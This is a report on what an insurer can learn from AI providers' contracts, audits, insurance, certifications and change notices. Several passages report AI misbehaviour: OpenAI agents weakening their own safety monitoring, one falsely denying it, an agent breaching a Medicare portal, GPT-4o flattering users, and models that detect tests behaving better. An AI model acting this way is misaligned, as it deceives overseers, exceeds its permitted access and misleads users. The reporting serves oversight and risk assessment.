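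The case helps employers because a vendor that is directly liable has a stronger reason to test its product. But it also hurts them, because Workday's main defence, that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", shifts responsibility to its customers. The court has ordered Workday to hand over its customer list. SGR's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* warns of disputes over indemnities and of claims against employers. The Duane Morris lawyers advise employers to review the indemnities and audit rights in their contracts.

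A frontier model provider would be harder to hold liable on the plaintiffs' theory, which depends on Workday having done part of the employer's job. A company that supplies a general-purpose model to a developer of hiring software has a stronger argument than Workday that it did none of the employer's job.

### Injury: the EU Product Liability Directive

EU law gives injured people a more direct claim for physical harm. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs older ones. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but does not have to show that anyone was careless.

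The new Directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It also makes the maker of a defective component liable if the component made the finished product defective. Components can be intangible, and they include digital services that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A model that an integrator accesses through an API appears to fit this definition, although no court has yet ruled on it.

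Suppose an integrator sells hospitals a tool that drafts discharge letters, the model swaps two doses, and a patient is injured. The patient could sue both the integrator and the model provider, and recover the full amount from either. The provider would escape liability if it showed that the integrator's product design or instructions caused the defect. It would presumably blame the prompt or the lack of a dose check. If the hospital had built the tool itself, it would be the manufacturer, because the Directive's definition includes those who develop a product for their own use.

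A provider could also argue that the discharge letter is information, not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed bad health advice, after a reader followed a column and left a horseradish poultice on for hours instead of minutes. The new Directive's preamble likewise does not treat information as a product. The comparison with a newspaper column seems weak, since producing the letter is what the software is for, but whether it holds will probably be one of the first questions to reach the courts.

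The Directive does not cover many of the harms that deployers worry about. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so a wrongly refused policyholder or a rejected job applicant could not use it. Companies cannot claim under it either.

Under the Directive, a court can also order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume a defect. A patient's lawyer might therefore obtain test records that the provider would never have shown the hospital.

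A contract cannot remove a maker's liability to the injured person, but it can affect which company ultimately bears the cost. A provider that had paid the patient might try to recover the money from the integrator under an indemnity like Microsoft's clause on high-risk use, as far as national law allowed. With open models, the integrator may bear the loss from the start, because the Directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. A firm that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

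### Insurance for AI errors

The insurer can also buy insurance against some of the risk. The policies it already holds may cover some AI errors because they do not mention AI. A professional liability policy, for example, pays for mistakes in a firm's services, and may do so whether a person or a program made them.

Underwriters have begun to close that gap. Verisk, which drafts standard forms for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury. W. R. Berkley, an American insurance group, drafted an exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies that extends to any actual or alleged use of AI. Other underwriters limit the cover instead of removing it. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported a broker's example of a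 $5 million policy that paid at most $25,000 for AI-related liability, less than 1% of a $4 million error like the one in the previous section.

Like providers, underwriters worry about a single fault that affects many customers at once. A broker can more easily place cover for a $400 million loss at one company than for 10,000 small losses with a common cause. A deployer should therefore check for new wording about AI whenever it renews a policy, including its cyber cover.

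Some underwriters now sell policies specifically for AI errors. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering cover through underwriters at Lloyd's of London for when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the outset. The cover includes legal claims. In an example given at the launch, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. At about 83,000 requests a month, that would raise monthly errors from roughly 4,200 to 12,500.

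Such a policy covers only deterioration. An assistant that stayed at 95% accuracy would keep making 4,200 errors a month without triggering it, and the insurer would have to catch those errors or bear the losses. The policy is better suited to hidden changes after signing, where the provider's standard terms offer the least protection.

To write a policy of this kind, the underwriter needs a measured starting point. It will want to know what the assistant does, which model it runs on, how it scored on a representative set of cases, and where a person checks the result. It may also ask about past errors and the provider's contract terms, and some underwriters rely on certificates, which the next section covers. The insurer would have to measure the starting score on its own claims and repeat the same test regularly. Otherwise it could not prove that the assistant had got worse.

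## Security attestations and independent audits

Outside auditors issue the certificates that some underwriters ask for, whereas the provider writes most of the other documents a customer receives. The most common certificates are security attestations, in which an independent auditor reports on or certifies an organisation's security or management controls. They mainly help answer the insurer's fourth question, on data and security.

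### How a SOC 2 Type II audit works

The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, maintains a family of reports called System and Organization Controls, or SOC. They date from 2011, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, and certified public accountants (CPAs) carry out the examinations. According to KPMG's *Beyond compliance high quality SOC audits*, the two main kinds are SOC 1, which concerns controls that affect customers' financial reporting, and SOC 2, which concerns security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

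The provider's managers first write a description of the system, stating which services the audit covers, which software, staff and procedures support them, and which other companies are involved, such as a cloud host. They also sign a statement that the description is accurate and the controls work. The provider therefore decides what the audit covers, although the auditor checks that the description is fair.

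The managers then choose which of the five areas to include, of which only security is compulsory. The AICPA's criteria are general, and each company designs its own controls to meet them. For example, one criterion is that a company should restrict access to people who need it, and a control for this might be that the IT department closes a departing employee's account within 24 hours.

A Type I report covers only whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year. If 400 employees left during the year, the auditor might pick 25 of them and compare the date each one left with the date IT closed their account. If IT had been late with 16 of the 400, a random sample of 25 would miss every late case about 35% of the time.

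The auditor lists any failures it finds as exceptions, often with a reply from management. A report with exceptions can still carry a clean opinion, for instance if another control made up for the failure, so a deployer that reads only the opinion will miss the exceptions. It should also read the list of controls that customers must operate themselves, such as keeping their access keys secret, because the auditor's conclusions assume that customers operate them.

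The report also covers only a past period. If the audit period ends in September and the insurer signs a contract the following June, no auditor has yet reported on the nine months since. Companies usually cover the gap with a "bridge letter", in which management states, without an auditor's confirmation, that nothing important has changed.

### ISO certificates and FedRAMP

Companies often list SOC 2 beside two international standards and an American government programme, as if the four were interchangeable.

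| | What the assessor examines | Who assesses it | What a customer can see | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | The company's own controls, against the AICPA's criteria | A CPA firm | A detailed report, in confidence | Covers a past period |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How the organisation manages information security | A certification body | A short certificate with its scope | Three years, with yearly checks |
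| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the organisation manages its AI systems | A certification body | A short certificate with its scope | Three years, with yearly checks |
| FedRAMP | A cloud service, against US government security requirements | Usually an accredited assessor, before the government authorises the service | A public listing; federal agencies can see more | Continues under regular monitoring |

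Amato explains in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that a SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion, not a certification. OpenAI's *Security Measures*, a contract document, blurs this distinction by referring to "SOC 2 Type II certification audits". A SOC 2 report is more informative for a customer than an ISO certificate because it shows what the auditor tested and what went wrong, while the certificate shows only that the organisation passed.

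ISO 42001 sets no error rate for AI models, although it sounds like the standard that would help the insurer most. It requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, and decide what to tell customers. The certifier checks that these processes exist and that staff follow them. A company could do all of this properly and still sell a model that misreads 5% of dental invoices.

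### What the main providers hold

stackposture's *OpenAI*, a third-party listing last checked in June 2026, shows a SOC 2 Type II report that covers OpenAI's API and the Enterprise, Edu and Team versions of ChatGPT. The report includes four of the five areas and leaves out processing integrity. OpenAI's ISO 27001 certificate covers the API, Enterprise and Edu, so a customer on the Team plan has the SOC 2 report but not the certificate. The listing also shows a SOC 3 report, a short summary of a SOC 2 audit that anyone can download.

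Anthropic also has a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO 27001 certificate for its commercial services, and it announced an ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025. AWS and Google Cloud had announced theirs in late 2024, and Microsoft followed in 2025. AWS's certificate covered Bedrock and three other AI services, while Microsoft's covered its Azure model service and a security product. These certificates last three years, so they should run until late 2027 or 2028 if the companies pass their yearly checks.

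A certificate's scope matters more than its name, particularly when a model is accessed through a cloud provider. Anthropic runs Claude for customers on Azure, so Microsoft's certificates are poor evidence of how that processing works, and the insurer would need Anthropic's as well. FedRAMP authorisations also cover only specific services. In 2025 US agencies gained access to Claude at the programme's High level through Google Cloud and the part of AWS reserved for government work. A private insurer with an ordinary commercial account may not get the same environment.

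Preview features are another gap in audit coverage. OpenAI warns that its beta services have not had the same auditing as its other services (see the section on warranties).

### Who can read the reports

Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer can request the latest audit reports in writing no more than once a year. The reports are OpenAI's confidential information, so a customer such as an insurer can show them only to affiliates, employees, contractors and agents who need them and are bound to keep them confidential. It could not quote them to a policyholder. If the law required it to show them to a regulator, it would have to make reasonable efforts to notify OpenAI first.

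The agreement in force since January 2026 probably has a similar arrangement, because OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* still referred to the audit reports in August 2026. The addendum also lets customers audit or inspect OpenAI themselves at most once a year, at their own expense, and only to confirm that it handles their data as agreed. Where data protection law permits, OpenAI can provide a summary of its audit reports instead. Hiring a consultant for a 15-day audit at $2,000 a day would cost the insurer $30,000, a tenth of its annual fee, and the findings would be OpenAI's confidential information.

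An insurer that buys finished software may be able to get the model provider's report through the software vendor. Salesforce, which builds on OpenAI's models, offers OpenAI's *SOC 2 Report* on its compliance website. Anyone who opens it accepts a binding confidentiality agreement with OpenAI on behalf of their employer, so a junior analyst should probably ask the legal department first.

An audit report is evidence, but the provider's liability comes from the contract. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promises to comply with its Security Measures, which include a penetration test (a simulated attack by security specialists) at least once a year. Customers can ask for a summary of the test and whether OpenAI has fixed the problems. OpenAI may change the measures, and if a change materially weakens security as a whole, the customer can terminate the contract. The customer must give notice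 within five business days after the change, so an insurer that checks the Security Measures page once a quarter would almost certainly miss the deadline.

### What the reports leave out

For question 4, a good SOC 2 report is probably the best evidence a small customer can get. It can show that the provider encrypts data, logs access, limits which employees can read customers' files and deletes data on schedule, if the provider included those controls. It doesn't settle whether the insurer may send the data. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, for example, an American health insurer must sign a separate healthcare addendum before it submits protected health information.

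The insurer can get partial answers to three more of its questions from the report. On safeguards, the auditor may have tested whether engineers need approval to change the live service, but that test doesn't measure how well a filter works. On changes, the availability criteria cover backups and recovery from outages, but not how long the provider will keep a model on sale. On incidents, the system description should disclose any serious failure of the controls during the audit period, but the insurer may not read about it until a year later.

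A security attestation report does not cover the model's accuracy, how it fails, or who pays for harm. An auditor could confirm that a provider stored a claim file securely, logged the request and returned the answer to the right customer, even if the answer was wrong.

Processing integrity, which OpenAI's report does not cover, is the audit area closest to accuracy. It concerns whether a system processes data completely, correctly and on time. An audit of it might catch an API that silently dropped the last ten pages of long files, as in the earlier example of a $4 million error. It would be much less likely to catch a model that received every page but overlooked a payment on one of them. The insurer should ask why a provider left this area out, though the reason may be that few customers request it.

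### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

On 26 October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral was testing under an Anthropic programme that lets outside researchers look for weaknesses. The agents got in through third-party software for sales, human resources and IT. Cathedral wrote in a draft report that the agents reached pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

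Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as limited. It said the researchers reached business contact information for customers and partners and some basic user account records, but not conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). Anthropic also said that Cathedral had earlier spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

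Anthropic accuses Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all of its testing. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. Neither company had named the vendors or the flaws involved when Chowdhary wrote.

According to Anthropic, the insurer's claim files were safe, but the name and email address of the person who manages its account may have been exposed. The insurer could still reasonably ask how this can happen to a company with a SOC 2 report and two ISO certificates.

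Audits can miss weaknesses partly because of their scope. A provider writes its system description around the services that customers use, which may exclude its recruitment software. Even for systems in scope, an auditor looks at how the provider vets its software suppliers, often by checking that it has collected their SOC 2 reports, and doesn't normally test the suppliers' products. Most of the audit involves comparing records with rules. A penetration test is closer to what Cathedral did, but a yearly test can go out of date quickly when agents can search for new weaknesses in an afternoon.

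Similarly, researchers exposed several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in September 2026, about three months after the listing showed the company's attestations as current. Yildirim calls this an ethical hack.

The attestations still have value, because SOC 2 auditors test monitoring, which Anthropic credits with spotting some of Cathedral's activity. A company without monitoring might have learned of the intrusion only from news reports. The insurer could usefully ask which outside software can reach its files and whether the last audit covered that software.

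### Reports without a real audit

A SOC 2 report is only as reliable as the firm that signed it. In March 2026 an anonymous author, DeepDelver, alleged in *Delve* that Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, produced false evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for firms that rubber-stamped them. The allegations cover both SOC 2 and ISO 27001, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) discusses the allegation that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical.

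Delve denies the allegations. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on them, so nobody has yet established that any particular SOC 2 report was issued without a real audit. Chio runs Coverbase, which sells tools for assessing vendors, and so has a commercial interest in doubts about SOC 2.

The AICPA has acted on accounting firms' reliance on outside SOC platforms. Carl Mayes, its vice president for ethics and firm quality, said that some firms rely too heavily on these platforms and do not apply enough judgment of their own, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. A firm's work does not meet professional standards if its reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical for different clients.

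Accounting firms review one another's work, and in May 2026 the AICPA told these reviewers that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, they may now compare several files, often about five, from different partners at the firm. Since June, AICPA staff have also planned to contact reviewers early in the process. These steps should make wholesale copying harder to hide, but they do less to change auditors' incentives, because the audited company pays the auditor and usually wants a clean report quickly. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* says that self-interest and undue influence also threaten the independence of an auditor with business ties to a provider of SOC 2 tools.

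The large model providers are not known to have used Delve. The risk is greater for an insurer that buys claims software from a small integrator, which may have needed a SOC 2 report within weeks to satisfy its first big customer. IANS warns that liability for a flawed certification may fall on the companies that relied on it, and Jackson Lewis' *The Delve Scandal* (2026) argues that buyers cannot treat the report as a formality. The insurer can look up the auditor's licence and peer review record, and check that the system description matches the product it is buying. If the description is so generic that it could also describe a payroll company, the insurer should ask to speak to the auditor.

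### Audits of safety claims

Several groups are trying to extend outside auditing to AI safety. The table compares a proposed framework, a standard already in use and one review of a frontier model.

| | Auditor's access | Who pays | What the result binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVERI's framework | Restricted at the lowest level, deep and confidential at higher levels | Donors fund AVERI; developers would probably pay for audits | Nothing so far |
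| AIUC-1 | The vendor's finished agent, policies and records | The vendor | The vendor, if it wants to keep the certificate |
| METR's review of Claude Opus 5.5 | The API, for ten business days | Nobody; METR worked unpaid | Nothing |

#### AVERI

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent safety audits of the leading developers (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Brundage and more than 30 co-authors (2026) described how auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against relevant standards, with secure access to non-public information.

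The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is comparable to the present situation, in which outsiders run limited tests with restricted access, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Level 4 would be "treaty-grade", meaning even rival governments could rely on the findings.

AVERI wants auditors to examine whole organisations, not only individual models, as Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss in an interview. A developer may replace a model within months, and its safety also depends on things that no test of the model reveals, such as who can copy the weights or override a warning before release. The interview also covers what Brundage calls the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen programmed diesel engines to reduce their emissions when they detected an official test. A developer could likewise give auditors a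 better-behaved model than the one it sells, and a model that detects a test could behave better during it without anyone at the company intending this.

An audit like this could help the insurer establish facts about the provider's conduct, such as whether customers receive the same model the provider tested. Standard contracts barely cover these facts, and an auditor could report them without revealing trade secrets. The insurer would still have to test the model on its own claim files.

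The main weakness of independent audits is that providers can decline them. Neither the Californian nor the New York law on frontier models requires one. EU rules go somewhat further. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice must normally have qualified outsiders test their most powerful models, but the findings go to the AI Office, not to deployers.

Funding is also a problem. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted, including donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder. That money pays for research on auditing. If developers pay for the actual audits, auditors will face the same pressure to please clients as the accountants who sell quick SOC 2 reports, and they will have far fewer other clients if one leaves.

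#### AIUC-1

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), one of AVERI's funders, takes a more commercial approach. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor reviews the vendor's controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or follow hidden instructions. They repeat these tests at least quarterly while the certificate is valid.

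This addresses the insurer's first two questions much more directly than SOC 2 does. The testers examine the finished product, including its prompts and filters, and repeat the tests regularly, so they may notice when a new version of the underlying model has made the product worse. However, the certificate would come from the integrator and is little evidence of how the model behaves in other products. The insurer would also need the test results, because a pass does not show how often the agent misreads a scanned form.

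AIUC also arranges insurance for certified agents, so it has a reason to want strict tests, since lax ones would lead to expensive claims. American fire insurers had a similar motive when they backed Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical goods. (An employee of its successor, UL Solutions, contributed to AVERI's paper.) But AIUC also benefits when more vendors pass. It is concerned with the losses its policies cover, and an underwriter loses no money when a policyholder accepts a wrong refusal without complaint.

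#### Reviews of a single provider

Reviews like METR's of Opus 5.5, described in the section on system cards, depend on the provider's cooperation, and access varies a good deal. In 2025, for example, METR reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and saw material that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR broadly agreed that the risk was very low. A reviewer can find a weak argument more easily by reading a company's confidential reasoning than by using the API for ten days, but Anthropic was free to ignore METR's conclusions.

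The insurer cannot commission a review like that. If it buys finished claims software, though, it could ask for a clause that requires the integrator to keep its SOC 2 report and any AIUC-1 certificate current, give notice within a few days if either lapses, and provide the test results. A lapse would then be a breach, and the insurer could end the contract without having to prove that the assistant had harmed anyone.

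## Notice of model changes, shutdowns and incidents

An audit report, a system card and the insurer's own tests all describe a service at one moment. Suppose the insurer tests its claims assistant in March on 2,000 past claims and finds errors in 3% of them. If the model changes in May, the 3% figure describes software that the insurer no longer uses. The insurer needs to know about the change in time to test again, and unless it can detect the change itself, it relies on the provider to tell it.

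### What can change under one name

A deployer's software requests a model by its identifier. Some identifiers include a date, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and refer to one fixed model version. An undated identifier can switch to a newer version without any change to the deployer's code. On the OpenAI Developer Community forum, one developer complains that the undated gpt-realtime-mini gives worse results in languages other than English than the version dated October 2025. This is only one report, but using the dated identifier takes no extra effort and removes the risk.

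Using a fixed model version keeps only the weights constant. Answers also depend on the filters around the model, the software and chips that run it, and the settings sent with each request. For example, Anthropic removed three settings that control randomness from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*, and requests that include them now fail. An insurer that had turned the randomness down, so that the same file produced much the same draft each time, would have to get that consistency through its prompts. It would learn of the change immediately from the error message, but a stricter filter or a faulty server produces no such message.

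Staff who use a chat product instead of the API usually cannot request a dated model version. ChatGPT users kept seeing the name GPT-4o even though, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the model had received five major updates since its launch about a year earlier.

### Notice in the standard terms

OpenAI promises to email a customer if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality". The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement, which requires 30 days' written notice. The clause is in the May 2025 agreement, and ConductAtlas quotes the same five-day limit from the terms dated January 2026.

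OpenAI initially decides whether an update meets that test. A new filter that made the assistant refuse one injury claim in twenty would be serious for the insurer, but OpenAI could reasonably believe that its service as a whole had improved. Leaving may also be expensive. Under OpenAI's May 2025 terms, any unpaid part of a minimum spending commitment becomes due immediately when the agreement ends, unless the customer terminated "for cause". It is unclear whether leaving because of an update counts as cause. The version for US government buyers adds a pro rata refund if OpenAI discontinues a service the agency has contracted for.

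Anthropic's main commercial terms have no clause about notice of model changes. They let Anthropic end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

OpenAI's customers have stronger rights when it hires a new sub-processor, meaning another company that handles their data. They have 30 days to object, about four times as long as the insurer has to react to a worse model, and OpenAI must try to find an alternative. If it can't, either side can terminate, and the customer gets back the relevant prepaid fees.

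### Retirement dates

Providers publish more precise commitments about retirement, the point at which a model stops answering requests. Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so 61 days later, on 30 November. The notice periods listed on its page have shortened considerably since early 2025.

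| Claude model | Announced | Retirement date | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2.1 and Sonnet 3 | 21 January 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 181 |
| Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 |
| Sonnet 3.5 | 13 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 76 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 114 |
| Haiku 3.5 | 19 December 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 62 |
| Haiku 3 | 19 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 60 |
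| Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 61 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 |
| Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 |

The policy has changed too. In an older copy of its *Model Deprecations* page, whose latest entry is from September 2024, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice for every model family except the little-used Claude 1. It also gave each model a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year after launch. The current page gives a "tentative" retirement date instead. The commercial terms do not list this page among the contract documents, so an insurer that planned around six months' notice in 2024 would have had little contractual basis to object when the period fell to two months.

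The tentative dates are still useful for choosing a model. Anthropic says it will not retire Claude Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, which gives a new customer nearly a year. The earliest retirement date for Haiku 4.5 passed on 15 October 2026, so a customer who builds on it now could get 60 days' notice at any time.

Sixty days is enough time to move one well-run assistant to a new model. If a claims handler needs two minutes to check each of 2,000 test answers, a full test takes about 67 hours, and the insurer may have to repeat it after adjusting its prompts. It would also have to measure a new baseline score for any insurance policy that covers deterioration in performance. A bank with 40 such tools would find this much harder. The notice period for Opus 4.5 also runs over Christmas. Customers of Sonnet 4.5 could hardly have prepared before the notice, because Anthropic's recommended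 replacement, Sonnet 5.5, appears to have come out only two days earlier.

OpenAI's policy promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down generally available models, three months for specialised variants and perhaps only two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to shut models down sooner for safety or compliance reasons. GPT-5 and o3 got the full six months, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got only three, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, although they are generally available models. OpenAI gives no reason on its page for the shorter notice. A customer on its forum objected to a shutdown "without required notice".

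That customer may have a contractual argument. OpenAI publishes the notice periods among the technical pages on its developer site, so its warranty about the Documentation may well cover them. OpenAI could reply that a notice policy does not describe how the service works. If the customer won, the direct loss might be the extra cost of migrating in a hurry, perhaps some overtime and a consultant's fee.

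Notices can also be wrong or go out of date. The forum post *Deprecation notice*, which reproduces an OpenAI email about shutdowns in 2026, includes a correction that one model is not being retired. In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 models to customers leaving o3 and GPT-5. By November it mostly recommended GPT-6.1, so a customer that had promptly tested the first replacement might have wanted to test the new one too.

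OpenAI announced in June that on 30 November it would shut down its Evals platform, which customers used to test their applications and gather evidence. An insurer that kept its test claims there had to move them elsewhere.

### Earlier dates from resellers and integrators

Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to the platforms it operates. Amazon sets its own dates for Claude on Bedrock, as does Google for the version of Claude it manages. Anthropic advises customers of any cloud platform to check the dates rather than rely on an email. Microsoft sets the retirement date for generally available models at 18 months after launch and stops taking new customers for them after 12 months. It can retire a model sooner if it finds compliance or security problems.

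A company that resells a model or builds a product on it can drop the model long before its developer does. On 31 July 2026 GitHub (2026) announced that its coding assistant, Copilot, would stop offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1 September, three months before Anthropic retired it. The German IT company T-Systems resells access to many developers' models, and its *Scheduled for Retirement* gives 30 November as the retirement date for Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic plans to keep all three until at least the middle of 2027. A T-Systems customer who had chosen Fable 5 in June would have had less than six months with it.

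Integrators can also pass notices along. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of its automation software that any workflow still using the two retiring models would fail after that date. An insurer that buys ready-made claims software would not receive Anthropic's email, so it needs a contract clause requiring the integrator to pass on such notices.

Providers tend to retire models fastest in chat products. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT on 13 February, and left the API unchanged. Business customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in the custom assistants they had built, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

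### Suspension and outages

A provider can also cut off a service that it has no plans to retire. Anthropic may suspend a customer's access because of an attack or other risk to the service, a legal prohibition, or a breach of Anthropic's usage rules by the customer or any of the customer's users. It may also suspend access if a vendor it depends on withdraws, or if serving the customer would materially increase its costs. It must make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. OpenAI's grounds in the May 2025 agreement are narrower: a legal requirement, a breach by the customer, or a security emergency. OpenAI must try to give notice beforehand and to limit the suspension to what the emergency requires.

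The US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026, and they returned on 1 July, according to the October 2026 Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. These were presumably Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days before the withdrawal.

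An insurer that had moved its assistant to one of them on the first day would have lost it for 19 days. At 2,700 requests a day, its handlers would have had to read about 51,000 files without help, or the insurer would have had to switch models overnight. Anthropic's 60-day promise was no protection, because it covers retirement. Under the contract, customers could expect only reasonable efforts at written notice, and no compensation. The provider had little choice, which is a good reason to keep a second model ready. (The federal arrangements for evaluating models before release belong to the next section.)

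Ordinary outages are more frequent and usually much shorter. Cloud companies often commit to a level of uptime, such as 99.9% (about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month), and give credits when they miss it. Anthropic's standard terms contain no such commitment and disclaim any warranty that use will be uninterrupted. The warranty in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has no uptime figure either. A customer that needs an uptime commitment has to look for one in a cloud platform's service-level agreement or negotiate it. Even then, it would cover only whether the service responds, not the quality of its answers.

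### Faults that customers noticed first

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published its full explanation on 2 May. Willison had called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin" but welcomed the full explanation.

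Users of ChatGPT learned of the change mainly by talking to the model. If the insurer's handlers had been using it to decide how to treat angry claimants, they might have received three days of bad advice. OpenAI's contract clause would probably not have required an email, since a model that flatters people can still do everything it could do before. A customer using a dated GPT-4o version through the API should have been unaffected.

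Dated versions did not help in the other case. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers were getting worse (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). Anthropic found three separate faults in the systems that ran the models. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Anthropic admitted that the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long (The Decoder, *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*).

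The first fault affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with more impact from 29 August, according to the notice that Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September. Anthropic had already reported another fault that affected two Opus models for 56.5 hours. It told customers about the faults on its public status page (*Model output quality*, 2025) and published a technical account on 17 September. Sonnet 4 customers were therefore notified about five weeks after the problem began, when Anthropic had already fixed it.

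Anthropic said the fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. If that meant 1%, the insurer would have received about 840 degraded answers to its 84,000 requests over those 31 days, and could not have identified them from the notice. It could have rechecked a sample of August's letters, or all of the high-value ones.

In its technical account, which Willison quotes, Anthropic stated that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Users had commonly suspected that it did. The commercial terms contain no such promise. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing so much technical detail, because an insurer can use it to design tests, such as a daily check for garbled characters.

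### Incidents that other people discover

The insurer's sixth question was what has gone wrong elsewhere. OpenAI has recently published more about this than most companies. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that by 16 October the company had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. OpenAI then described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of those agents falsely denied doing so (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, ABC News, October 2026).

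Such reports are useful to a deployer that gives an agent access to its systems, because the deployer can recreate the situation and see what its own agent does. However, they come late, and a deployer may have run an agent for months before reading about a problem from May.

In the clearest example of delay, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An ordinary customer using a similar agent could hardly expect to hear sooner than a national government whose own portal was breached.

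The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, by Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya (2026), examines this kind of disclosure across 13 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It draws on over 150 published sources and divides four practices into 19 processes, according to *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026). It rates the companies that lead on each practice separately from the rest.

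The report rated the leaders' progress on reporting incidents and policy violations, the weakest of the four practices, as "moderate" and everyone else's as "limited". The leaders did best on sharing usage information, where their progress was "significant", but the report's summary rates the others' progress "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another. Some companies report security incidents voluntarily, but they often overlook wider harms to users and society. The report concludes that the public does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

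These ratings are broad and measure what companies publish, not what they tell customers in private. Several of the rated companies helped found the Partnership on AI, which might make it lenient with them, but its conclusion is critical enough that this seems a minor concern. The insurer most needs the missing figure, because it can't learn much from ten reported failures without knowing how many went unreported.

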